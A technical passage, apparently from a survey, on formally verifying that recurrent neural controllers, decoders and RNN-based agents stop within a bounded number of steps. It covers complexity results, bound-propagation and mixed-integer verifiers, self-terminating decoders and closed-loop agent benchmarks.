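Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, note that even deciding whether a label can change is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method that solved every such verification problem quickly would also solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems quickly, and nobody has found one.

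Termination is hard in this sense even with K = 1. A standard NP-hard problem is deciding whether any assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies all m clauses of a logical formula. Each clause lists up to three conditions on different variables, such as "x_1 is true, or x_2 is false, or x_3 is true", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause above, compute

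1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − (1 − x_2) − x_3)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, this expression is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score of "go" is the sum of this expression over all clauses, minus m times the distance from each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The subtraction discourages fractions, and a ReLU network can compute it because the distance is x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1). The score of "stop" is m − 0.5.

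Rounding an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total, because it changes each of the m clause values by at most the distance moved and removes a penalty of m times that distance. The total is therefore highest at a true-or-false assignment. If that assignment satisfies every clause, the total is m and the controller continues. Otherwise the total is at most m − 1 and the controller stops. So some input keeps the controller running past the first step exactly when the formula has a solution.

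The inputs in this construction form a box of radius 0.5. Multiplying their distance from the centre by 500 in the first layer would create the same problem at a radius of 0.001, so hard cases exist at every radius above zero. NP-hardness describes how worst-case time grows with problem size, so it does not imply that verifying a *given* network takes longer as δ grows. That network has a fixed maximum number of binary variables, and once δ reaches 2, the perturbation set contains every valid picture and can't grow further.

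NP-hardness does not make every real query slow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes robustness checks with α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. In the main experiments, the verifier timed out on about 1% of queries for digits and for small colour photographs, 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for a network that helps aircraft taxi.

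### Is a larger radius always harder?

Verification is often hardest close to the critical radius. Well below it, the stop signal usually has a wide margin, and a rough bound may be enough for a proof. Just below it, the margin is tiny and the bounds must be almost exact. Counterexamples exist just above the radius but may be rare, while far above it they may be so common that a short search finds one.

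The second controller in the previous section's worked example, with the constant 2.6, shows how quickly counterexamples can become common as δ grows. The original input is x = 1, and the controller overruns its limit for every x above 1.05. About 1% of the permitted inputs are counterexamples at δ = 0.051, and 8% are at δ = 0.06. At δ = 0.5 the share is 45%, so a few random trials would almost certainly find a counterexample.

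Measurements on classifiers support the first half of this explanation. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built classifiers from polynomials and placed each test input at a distance of 0.02 from a known point where the label changes. At a perturbation radius of 0.015, α,β-CROWN proved all five cases, in about 8 seconds each. With a limit of 300 seconds, it proved four at 0.019 and only one at 0.0199. The proofs that succeeded still took about 7 or 8 seconds, so each case in these tests was either proved quickly or not proved within the limit.

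Bosman and colleagues also found many timeouts near the radius where the answer changes from true to false. They verified three small digit classifiers with SYMPHONY, a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, and allowed an hour per query. 474 of the 798 runs timed out. They deliberately tested many radii near the transition, so this rate is not typical of ordinary queries.

Most of the queries Bosman and colleagues expected to have counterexamples also timed out, which gives less support to the idea that very large radii are easy. They suggest that SYMPHONY was slow to find counterexamples because it has no specialised attack. A large radius is easy only for a solver that can quickly find one of the many counterexamples, and branch and bound alone may not do so.

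An attack doesn't always find one either. Tjeng and colleagues obtained an exact answer for every test picture on the four classifiers in the table above, so they knew which failures projected gradient descent had missed. It missed 6% of all failures at a radius of 0.1 and 20% at 0.4. These totals include pictures that the classifiers mislabelled without any perturbation, which were counted as found. The attack missed most often when the smallest perturbation that changed the label was only just within the permitted radius.

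A timeout is therefore poor evidence that a property is false. Troxell and colleagues tested this with 225 problems in which the label could not change, so every property was true. They gave five leading verifiers ten minutes per problem. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, solved 193, and the least successful solved 105, partly because it did not support some of the networks. Many of the failures were timeouts. Some verifiers reported counterexamples that did not exist, often because of numerical tolerances when the radius was 99.9% of the critical radius.

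### Evidence from newer solvers

Verifiers have improved considerably since Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with SCIP 6.0, but current ones still prove fewer properties as the perturbation set grows. The results below show how solvers behave, but they all concern classifiers, so we can't infer from them how many digit strings a current solver could decide.

*FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for images in which only a few pixels may change, but each by any amount. This resembles the perturbation set for sentences, which limits the number of replaced words. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it verified 99.8% of the candidate cases when three pixels could change, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. The drop may partly reflect the number of ways to choose the pixels, which in a 28 by 28 image rises from about 80 million for three to 2.4 trillion for five. The 99.8%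 also includes two networks that were tested only with three pixels, because they were already difficult to verify.

A stricter property covers every pair of nearby inputs, not just those near one original input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a confident prediction can change between two such inputs. On one benchmark, the tool proved the property at a radius of 0.001 for every confidence threshold of 0.6 or higher. At a radius of 0.01, it ran out of time or memory for thresholds up to 0.8.

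Troxell and colleagues compared the timeouts of five verifiers with several properties of each problem and found that the radius is only an indirect measure of difficulty. The share of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when the result was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. In one family of problems, the sensitivity was confined to a few coordinates, but the verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. In another, many units were unstable, the bounds were loose and the sensitivity was spread over many coordinates. Any of these factors could make a termination query time out, so counting its unstable units would not be enough to identify the cause.

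Allowing more time often helps little. Liao and colleagues tried to verify the 500-ReLU digit classifier at a radius of 0.026, where attacks showed that at most 90% of the pictures could be robust. With a limit of 10 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 33% of the pictures robust. Raising the limit to 2,000 seconds increased this to 40%, which left half of all pictures undecided. A complete mixed-integer encoding with a limit of 10,000 seconds also reached 40%, and took about 6,100 seconds on average.

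By contrast, α,β-CROWN left no pictures undecided on a network with 107,496 ReLUs and took about 2 seconds per picture. The network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and it labelled only 29% of unperturbed pictures correctly.

A longer time limit helps little because the number of cases a solver must examine can double with every additional ReLU it has to split, while the number it can examine grows only in proportion to the time available. In that worst case, raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds allows fewer than eight more splits along each branch. Raising the captioner's limit from 30 minutes to 10 hours would allow about four.

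## What can be done when the exact solver does not finish?

A solver that has timed out will complete only a few more splits if given extra time, so the engineer needs to change something else. The engineer can accept an approximate proof, train a network that is easier to verify, or design the stopping rule so that the limit holds for any weights.

### Linear bounds carried back through time

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each unit but does not track how the unit depends on the input. Linear bound propagation keeps a simplified form of that dependence by bounding each score above and below with linear functions of the inputs. *POPQORN* appears to have been the first method to compute guaranteed bounds this way for recurrent networks.

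The calculation works backward from the last step, where a score is a weighted sum of hidden units and each unit applies a ReLU or another curve to its input. Replacing each curve with a line above it if the unit's weight is positive, or below it if the weight is negative, gives an upper bound on the score that is linear in the previous hidden state and the current input. Repeating this at each earlier step eliminates the hidden states and leaves a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If each input number can change by up to ε, the maximum of this bound is its value at the original inputs plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

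The two-unit controller from the worked example on mixed-integer programming shows how much depends on the choice of line. It overruns its limit of two steps only if u_2 exceeds 0.6. The input of u_2 is 2u_1 − 2v_1 − 1.5, where u_1 = x, v_1 = ReLU(x − 1) and x lies within δ of 1, for δ up to 1. Because v_1 has a negative weight, the upper bound needs a line below the ReLU. Any line a(x − 1) with a between 0 and 1 is valid, and it gives

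input of u_2 ≤ 2x − 2a(x − 1) − 1.5 ≤ 0.5 + 2(1 − a)δ

With a = 0, this is the interval bound, which proves the property up to δ = 0.05. With a = 1/2 the proof works up to δ = 0.1, and with a = 1 it works up to δ = 1. All three lines are sound, but a method that fixes a = 1/2 in advance fails for δ between 0.1 and 1, where a = 1 proves the property without any search.

An LSTM is harder to bound because it multiplies one curved function by another. *POPQORN* bounds each product between two planes and finds the planes by gradient descent, which is slow. On 16 graphics processors, computing bounds for 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours with 4 time steps and a day with 14.

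The tests used handwritten digits cut into pieces, one per time step. For each picture, a binary search found the largest radius at which the bounds could prove that the label would not change. An attack then looked for the smallest change that altered the label. The table gives average per-pixel radii for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Pieces | Largest radius proved | Smallest radius attacked |
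|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 |
| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The critical radius lies between the last two columns. For the plain network, the attacked radius is 13 times the proved radius with 4 pieces and 35 times with 14. Most of this widening comes from the bounds, because the attacked radius changes little with length while the proved radius falls by more than half. The attack may also account for part of the gap.

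### Choosing better planes

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) presents PROVER, a verifier that chooses its bounding planes to suit the property being verified. To bound a product of two gates from below, PROVER samples 100 points and uses a small linear program to find the plane closest beneath them. This plane might still rise above the surface between the sampled points, so PROVER calculates the largest violation exactly, using the points where the slope of the difference between the plane and the surface is zero, and lowers the plane by that amount.

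PROVER repeats this with points from four triangular parts of the region, which gives five valid planes for each bound. Any weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the method stays sound whatever the weights are. PROVER adjusts the weights by gradient descent to improve the final comparison between labels. In a one-cell example, the planes that fitted most closely gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct score's lead, which was too low for a proof. Adjusting the weights raised the bound above zero, to 0.01, which was enough.

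Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten pictures of digits, each cut into seven pieces. When only the first piece could change, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per picture, while PROVER took 65 seconds without adjusting the weights and 348 seconds with the adjustment. Both versions of PROVER also certified larger perturbation radii. Length was still the main obstacle, since when every piece could change by up to 0.01, the adjusted version certified 91% of pictures cut into four pieces but only 63% of those cut into seven.

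PROVER also verified larger networks, including a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units each. On a speech classifier with 35 words, it certified 75% of recordings against disturbances of −110 decibels and 46% against disturbances of −100. These disturbances are very quiet. At −100 decibels, the largest change is a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude.

### Sets of hidden states

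*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) works forward, using star sets to track every hidden state the network can reach. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear limits on the weights. It can take any flat-sided convex shape, including the rotated square that caused the wrapping effect for intervals.

In the exact version, an unstable ReLU splits a star in two, one part for negative inputs and one for positive. The method is complete, but n hidden units can produce up to 2^(nT) stars after T steps. Tran and colleagues tested it on a small speaker-recognition network with 25 randomly generated inputs, each held constant over time. For one input, the method produced 3 stars after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and the running time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. For another input,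 it never produced more than one star and took 0.02 seconds. At 20 steps, the method was on average about ten times as fast as the tool of Akintunde and colleagues, which unrolls the network.

The exact version also found counterexamples on a network that RnnVerify, an earlier tool based on invariants, had reported as robust for all 25 inputs. RnnVerify gave the same result when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. An error in a supposedly sound tool can go unnoticed for years if nobody has exact answers to check its results against.

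The approximate version replaces each unstable ReLU with the triangle from the linear relaxation, so the number of stars does not grow. Another setting skips the linear programs that tighten the ranges. On a network with two layers of four memory units, after 20 steps, the version with tight ranges proved 21 of 25 cases in an average of 509 seconds, while the fastest setting proved 12 in 0.43 seconds.

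### Splitting a few units

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* combines *POPQORN*'s bounds with a limited search. When the bounds fail to prove the property, the method takes the units whose ranges include zero and ranks them by their estimated influence on the correct label's score. It keeps the top five and splits them one at a time, starting with the earliest step because an early error affects every later step. If the bounds prove the property in every resulting case, the property holds. If the budget runs out first, the method returns "unknown", so it is sound but incomplete.

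For the first 50 test samples of each dataset, the experiments raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed. The method then tried to prove the property at that radius. The table shows how many of the 50 colour photographs it succeeded on for ReLU networks.

| Pieces per photograph | 64 hidden units | 128 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 25 |
| 12 | 26 | 22 |
| 24 | 12 | 8 |
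| 32 | 12 | 4 |

A sample can count as recovered even if its proved radius grew by only 0.001. On pen strokes with 30 to 45 steps, the method recovered between 3 and 6 samples for the 128-unit ReLU networks. It also helped small LSTMs, but with seven steps it recovered at most 15 of the 50 samples.

A split is less useful if the verifier does not apply the limit it places on the input. The published procedure narrows the chosen unit's range and recomputes the later ranges, but still takes the final maximum over the whole perturbation set. In the worked example, splitting v_1 gives one case with v_1 = 0, where x must be at most 1. Without that limit in the final maximum, the bound in this case is 0.5 + 2δ, no better than the interval bound.

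### What termination adds

The tests of all four methods checked whether a class label stays the same on inputs of a fixed length. *POPQORN* covers only classifiers because it is less clear what counts as a mistake in other tasks. It is clear for termination, but verifying a controller presents two difficulties that verifying a classifier does not.

One source of error is the jump in the fed-back input when a different token gets the highest score. A verifier can treat each token that remains possible as a separate case, as the exact methods do. The feedback then adds no error, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Two possible tokens at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences, which would take 12 days to check at one second each.

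Alternatively, the verifier can merge the possible embeddings into one set and continue with a single case. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A box around them lets both coordinates range from 0 to 1. A unit that adds the coordinates gets 1 for either token, but the box allows anything from 0 to 2. Limiting the next input to weighted averages of the two embeddings restores the correct sum. These averages still include (0.5, 0.5), which neither token produces, and the error carries into every later step.

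The other difficulty is that different inputs may stop at different steps. A controller satisfies the property if it stops at *any* of the first K steps, whereas a classifier's label is read only once, at the end. Suppose the continue margins are m_1 = x and m_2 = −x, for x between −0.1 and 0.1. The controller stops at the first step if x is zero or negative and at the second otherwise, so it always stops within two steps. But each margin can reach 0.1, so a verifier that bounds them separately cannot prove this.

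The verifier can bound a weighted average of the margins instead. The smallest margin is never above such an average, so an upper bound of zero or less on the average proves termination. Here (m_1 + m_2)/2 is zero for every x, which is enough for the proof. PROVER's gradient descent could presumably search for good weights as it does for planes. None of the papers on these four methods tries this, and *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* leaves encoder-decoder networks, which include captioners and translators, to future work.

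### Certificates for contexts of any length

The methods so far need a fixed number of steps, and their cost grows with it. Xie and Alanwar found certificates that cover any number of steps at a fixed cost, for networks in which each number in the hidden state follows

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t

with a_t at least 0 and below 1. Both a_t and u_t must come from the layer's input and not from its hidden state. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, has this form. So do minGRU, a simplified gated network, and one version of an earlier design called S4D.

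Old errors in such a state shrink fast enough that new ones cannot build up without limit. If a_t is always 0.9 and u_t can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This bound holds for any number of steps. When a_t also varies within a range, the bound is wider but still has a simple formula.

An LSTM or GRU does not qualify, because its gates depend on the hidden state. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on film reviews, the radius that intervals could certify for a perturbed word 16 steps before the end was about a ten-thousandth of the radius for the word adjacent to the end. Intervals certified nothing at 64 or 128 steps. At 64 steps, linear bounds still certified at least a tenth of their adjacent-word radius on all 20 documents tested for each network, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute.

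Even for a suitable recurrence, these certificates don't bound output length. They concern the label the network gives after the last word of a document, when any number of copies of a perturbed passage comes before it. The number of copies is set outside the network, whereas a controller determines its own number of steps. The controller's next input also depends on its state through the chosen token, which breaks the condition on a_t and u_t. A verifier could allow any token at each step, but this is very loose. For two models trained for the purpose, certificates covered 85.5% and 75.7% of documents when they allowed one repeated neutral word, but none when they allowed a choice of 8 words.

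Another, more basic obstacle is that a useful controller should continue at first and stop later, so its best-scoring output has to change at some step. A certificate that the same output scores best at every length would show that the controller either stops immediately or never stops. Xie and Alanwar also certify the result in the limit of infinitely many copies, but that certificate does not cover any finite length, so it gives no value for K.

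### Training a network to be easier to verify

Verification is easier if the network has few unstable ReLUs, and training can encourage this. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty to the training objective for each ReLU. If L and U are the bounds on its input, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + L·U)

If L and U have the same sign, the unit is stable and their product is positive, so the penalty lies between −1 and −0.76. If the range extends far to both sides of zero, the penalty approaches 1. Training uses interval arithmetic to compute the bounds because it is fast and has usable gradients.

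Xiao and colleagues also simplified the network by penalising large weights, setting tiny ones to zero and removing ReLUs that almost always stayed on the same side of zero. The table shows the effect of adding each change in turn for a digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Pictures proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
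| Penalty on weights added | 99.00% | 82% | 22 s |
| Tiny weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89% | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 92% | 6.4 s |
| ReLU-stability penalty added | 98.68% | 94% | 0.49 s |

The first row comes from only 100 pictures, with a limit of an hour each, while the others come from 10,000 pictures, with a limit of two minutes each. Most of the gain came from the simplest changes. The stability penalty then made solving 13 times as fast but lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. These times exclude the 4 to 10 seconds needed to set up each problem, so the speedup in total time is smaller.

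The stability penalty reduced accuracy more on colour photographs. At a radius of 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 51% to 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for such photographs may need more unstable units.

Interval-based training goes further by computing the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows and training the network to give the right answer even then. The finished network may need no exact solver, because the interval bounds are already tight enough. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, a network that Mirman and colleagues had trained against bounds of this kind had a certified share of 35% on the same photographs, with 54% accuracy. That share is well above the exact solver's 20%, although Mirman and colleagues used a slightly smaller radius and only 500 pictures.

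All these results are for feed-forward classifiers. A recurrent controller uses the same weights at every step, so training would have to keep each unit stable at all K steps. Training would also have to keep the leading token's score well above the others, or the number of possible sequences would still grow.

Xie and Alanwar's film-review experiments give some idea of how much accuracy recurrent networks lose when trained for robustness. Ordinary models reached 86% to 91% accuracy, while the first models trained with intervals to resist synonym substitutions reached only 62% to 68%. With a later training schedule that included the any-length certificate in the objective, small minGRU models averaged 83.7% accuracy, with certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of documents. However, these models quickly lose earlier information, and after 4,096 neutral words their output carried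 no detectable trace of the original review.

The experiments also showed that training can satisfy the objective without achieving its purpose. In Mamba and minGRU, whatever enters a state is scaled by roughly 1 − a_t, so a slower state takes in less at each step. If the error entering the state at each step has radius 1 − a, the state's error after 100 steps is 1 − a^100, which is almost 1 for a = 0.9 but only 0.095 for a = 0.999. Both errors eventually approach 1, so slowing the state down only delays the error, but an objective that covers only 100 steps rewards it. A controller trained to be verifiable up to K steps could likewise behave badly soon after step K.

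### A hard cap

The simplest guarantee comes from a counter that stops the controller at step K, which ensures ℓ(x′) ≤ K for every input without any verification of the weights. But the counter cuts off any output still running at step K, whether it is a runaway output or a long answer that somebody needs, such as one of the longer United Nations translations mentioned earlier.

A capped output can also look normal. With a cap at the fourth step, the digit captioner's four-digit reading of a single 3 would become "3", "3", "5", which looks like any other three-digit caption. Software that uses a cap should therefore report whether the cap or the controller ended the run.

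Verifying the uncapped controller is still useful when a cap of K steps is in place. If the mixed-integer program proves that the uncapped controller stops within K steps for every permitted input, the cap never changes the output for those inputs. If the solver times out, the cap still prevents an endless run, but nobody knows how many outputs it may make worse.

### Decoders that must stop

A cap acts from outside the network. Welleck and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a decoder that never stops under greedy decoding, also proposed a decoder that is guaranteed to stop because of how it computes the probability of the end token.

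Let c_t be the total probability of all the other tokens at step t, so that the end token has probability 1 − c_t. At each step the network produces a number g_t between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant fixed in advance, and sets

c_t = g_t · c_(t−1), with c_0 = 1

The other tokens share c_t according to their usual scores. Since every g_t is at most 1 − ε,

c_t = g_1 · g_2 · … · g_t ≤ (1 − ε)^t

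Once c_t falls below one half, the end token has more than half of the probability, so greedy decoding must choose it and stop. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.505 at step 68 and 0.4998 at step 69, so the decoder stops by step 69. The argument does not depend on the input, the hidden state or the trained weights, so it holds at any perturbation radius, even if an adversary changes the input at every step.

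For a chosen limit K, ε must be at least 1 − 2^(−1/K) if the end token wins ties. This is about 0.0325 for K = 21 and 0.0007 for K = 1,000. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 1 − 0.0007 rounds to 1, so c_t might never shrink and the guarantee would no longer hold. The software should compute c_t in a more precise format.

The guarantee has a cost in quality, part of which follows from the formula. In a text of n tokens before the end, the correct token at step t can have a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t, however good the network is. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, therefore rises by a factor of at least

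(1 − ε)^(−(n+1)/2)

compared with a network that divides the probability among the other tokens in the same way but gives the end token none until the text is over. With ε = 0.01, this factor is 1.29 for a text of 50 tokens and 2.7 for one of 200. Welleck and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their experiments on Wikipedia text, where larger values of ε gave worse perplexity and small ones came close to the unmodified network.

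The effect appears much sooner with random sampling than with greedy decoding. The probability of still running after n steps is at most the product of the bounds on c_1 to c_n, which is (1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2). With ε = 0.01, fewer than 1% of sampled outputs would be longer than 30 tokens, while the greedy limit is 69 tokens.

In this design the end token's probability can never go down, which suits language poorly. An end is plausible after a complete sentence but not two words into the next one. Choi and colleagues (2023), in *A Non-monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, therefore require only that the probability stay above a rising floor:

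P(end at step t) = f_t + (1 − f_t) · s_t, where f_t = 1 − (1 − ε)^t

Here s_t is an ordinary sigmoid output between 0 and 1. The end token's probability can rise after one sentence and fall during the next, as long as it never drops below the floor f_t. The floor passes one half at the same step as before, so the greedy limit for ε = 0.01 is still 69. Choi and colleagues report better perplexity than with the original design, but the minimum penalty calculated above applies to both designs because it comes from the floor.

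A self-terminating decoder or a cap rules out endless runs, with little drawback where the limit can be generous. Neither keeps output length stable under small perturbations. With greedy decoding and ε = 0.01, a small perturbation could still stretch an answer from 5 tokens to 69, and an answer that needs 100 tokens can't be completed. Showing that the output for a particular input stays close to its normal length still requires a proof about the trained network.

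## How is termination checked when the controller acts in an environment?

An agent's run ends when its environment reaches a goal state, so a proof of termination has to cover the agent and its environment together. Changing the stopping rule is enough to make a decoder stop by a given step, but it can't ensure that an agent reaches its goal, because a hard cap on steps would only stop the agent before it got there.

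### The closed loop

At each step the environment gives the agent an observation, the agent updates its memory and acts, and the environment moves to a new state. Hosseini and colleagues write this loop as a set of equations. For one agent, in the notation used so far, they become

x_t = observe(s_(t−1))

h_t = remember(x_t, h_(t−1))

a_t = act(h_t)

s_t ∈ next(s_(t−1), a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the environment after step t, and s_0 is the initial state. The observation x_t may leave out much of the state, as it does for the grid agents that see only adjacent cells. The last line has "∈" because "next" gives a set of possible states. Wind, for example, can carry the same craft to different places after the same action. If the set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic.

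The stop signal is a state in the goal region G, and the output length is the number of actions up to and including the one that reaches G. If S is a set of starts outside G, termination within K steps becomes

for every s_0 in S and every run that the environment allows, some s_t with 1 ≤ t ≤ K is in G

The initial state can be uncertain, in which case S contains every state within δ of the intended one. Uncertainty can also enter at every step, through "next". The same equations cover sensor errors if the environment generates an error at each step and stores it in its state.

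A robot on a straight track shows how the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The goal is at position 0, and the robot arrives if it ends a step between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action lowers its position by 1. If it starts between 2.3 and 2.7, its position is between 0.3 and 0.7 after two steps and between −0.7 and −0.3 after three. The robot arrives at the second step if it starts at 2.5 or below and at the third step otherwise, so it always terminates within three steps.

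Now suppose the vehicle starts at exactly 2.5, but wind can shift it by up to 0.1 at every step. After two steps, its position again lies between 0.3 and 0.7. But the wind can put it at 0.52 and then blow it to −0.58, past the goal. It then keeps driving in the same direction, so it never reaches the goal.

When runs reach the goal at different steps, a verifier can't check each step separately. It can instead use a model of the environment that keeps a run in the same state once it reaches the goal. A run then reaches the goal within K steps exactly when its state after K steps is in the goal, so the verifier only has to check that last state. This adds an if-then rule at each step, which needs binary variables in a mixed-integer program.

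### Unrolling the agent

Akintunde and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, so only the starting state is uncertain. Their procedure uses the solver to check whether any permitted run has stayed outside the goal at every step so far. If none has, the property is proved. Otherwise, the procedure adds another step and checks again, up to the limit. In the windless robot example, only the runs that start above 2.5 have not reached the goal within two steps, and all runs reach it within three.

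However, their specification language did not support the robot's two-sided goal. The procedure needs the *negation* of the goal as a list of linear constraints, but this negation, "below −0.5 or above 0.5", is a choice between two constraints. Extra binary variables can express such a choice, and later versions of the language allow it.

To compute the action at step t, Akintunde and colleagues unroll the agent into a feed-forward network that takes all t observations as its input. The network needs the last observation only in its last recurrent layer, so the earlier layers have to carry it along. They tried two ways of doing this:

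- *Input on Start* multiplies every observation by the input weights W_x in the first layer and carries the results.
- *Input on Demand* carries the raw observations and multiplies each one when its turn comes.

Input on Start and Input on Demand give the same outputs if the units that carry waiting observations let negative numbers through, which a plain ReLU doesn't. The pendulum agent has 16 hidden units and observes two numbers, an angle and a speed, so each waiting observation takes up 16 numbers under Input on Start but only two under Input on Demand. For a property about the angle after eight steps, Input on Start produced a program with 11,130 variables and Input on Demand one with 4,970. With an angle limit of π/10, the solving time fell from 693 seconds to 0.7. Akintunde and colleagues describe Input on Demand as faster in all cases, but in their results it was slightly slower in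 a few cases at two or three steps.

Both schemes repeat a lot of work because each step adds a new unrolled network that starts again from the first observation. Ten steps therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the recurrent layer. The waiting observations add to this, and the published variable counts for both schemes exactly fit a cubic formula in the number of steps.

### Encoding one step at a time

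Hosseini and Lomuscio's *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023) removed the repetition. Its program keeps the hidden state from step t − 1 as a set of variables and defines the state at step t from it, so ten steps need only ten copies. Wang and colleagues had encoded their digit captioner in much the same way, with a fed-back token in place of the environment. The ReLUs use the big-M constraints described earlier.

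The encoding also allows several recurrent layers and an environment with more than one possible next state. If wind can shift the agent by any amount within a range, the encoding adds a continuous variable to each step, limited to that range. The solver then chooses the wind along with the starting state when it looks for a counterexample.

Hosseini and colleagues kept this encoding and added bound propagation. Their tool first propagates ranges of possible values through the agent and the environment, step by step. If the ranges are too wide to prove the property, the tool uses them to simplify the mixed-integer program before solving it.

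They illustrate this with a small network that receives two inputs, p and q, between 0 and 1 at every step:

y_1 = ReLU(q − p)

y_2 = ReLU(p + q)

z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)), with z_0 = 0

The property is that z_t is at most 2. Interval arithmetic gives z_1 ≤ 1, z_2 ≤ 2 and z_3 ≤ 3, so it proves the property at the second step but not at the third. The ranges also show that p + q is never negative, so y_2 equals p + q and needs no binary variable. The remaining program can easily be solved by hand. If q is at least p, then y_1 − y_2 = −2p, and otherwise it is −(p + q). Neither is positive, so z_t is 0 at every step. Hosseini and colleagues call simplifying y_2 in this way adaptive splitting, although it removes cases before the search begins.

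These three methods are exact only for the environment as encoded in the program. Real physics involves sines, cosines and products, which the program has to replace with piecewise-linear approximations. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the environment. The approximation can be made as accurate as needed, but a proof about it covers the original environment only if it also allows for the remaining error. The proof can do this by treating the error, up to a proven bound, as an extra disturbance at every step, like additional wind.

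### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags in changing wind. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 units and chooses one of three engines or none. The property to verify is that the craft's angle is smaller than ε after exactly t steps, with ε set to π/30, π/20 or π/10. The table shows how verification time depends on the number of steps. It doesn't show how time depends on δ, because ε is a tolerance on the angle rather than a perturbation radius, or how often agents terminate, because an angle limit is not a stopping condition. Each entry gives the fastest and slowest of the three times, in seconds, with a limit of 10,000.

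| Steps | Unrolling | Step-by-step encoding | With bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0–0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Dropping the repeated unrolling gave the largest gain, making the check about a hundred times as fast at five steps. Hosseini and colleagues report a further speedup from bounds and splitting of about an order of magnitude for the larger step counts, but at ten steps it was 3.5 to 4 times. This further speedup was far greater at the first two steps, where the bounds alone were enough for a proof.

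All three methods still slow down steeply as the number of steps grows. Between five and ten steps, each additional step multiplied the time by 1.8 to 1.9 for the step-by-step encoding and by 1.5 to 1.6 for the newest method. If the time kept growing by a factor of 1.5 per step, checking 20 steps would take six to nine hours, and 20 steps cover only the beginning of a landing.

Another test by Hosseini and colleagues is closer to termination. Two or four agents move around a plane with an equal number of landmarks, and the properties concern whether one agent gets within 0.1 of a landmark. They report that the agent reaches a landmark and stays there for a set time, but does not satisfy the property of repeatedly returning to one. By their printed formulas, the first property implies the second, so the two results can't both be right, and they may have swapped the labels. The solving time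 grew almost exponentially with the number of steps here too.

### Several possible outcomes

When each action can have several outcomes, the number of runs to check multiplies with every step, so three outcomes at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) studied how hard this makes it to verify feed-forward agents, which have no memory. They wrote properties in a branching logic that can combine "on every path" with "on some path", such as "whatever happens at the first step, some outcome of the second step is safe".

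For properties of this kind with a bounded number of steps, verification is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. The hardness proof uses a logical formula of the form "for every value of v_1 there is a value of v_2 such that…". The environment sets the variables one by one, and the agent's network counts the satisfied clauses. Being in coNEXPTIME means that whenever a property is false, there is evidence of this that a computer could check in exponential time. This gives an upper limit on the difficulty, and the exact difficulty lies somewhere between the two bounds.

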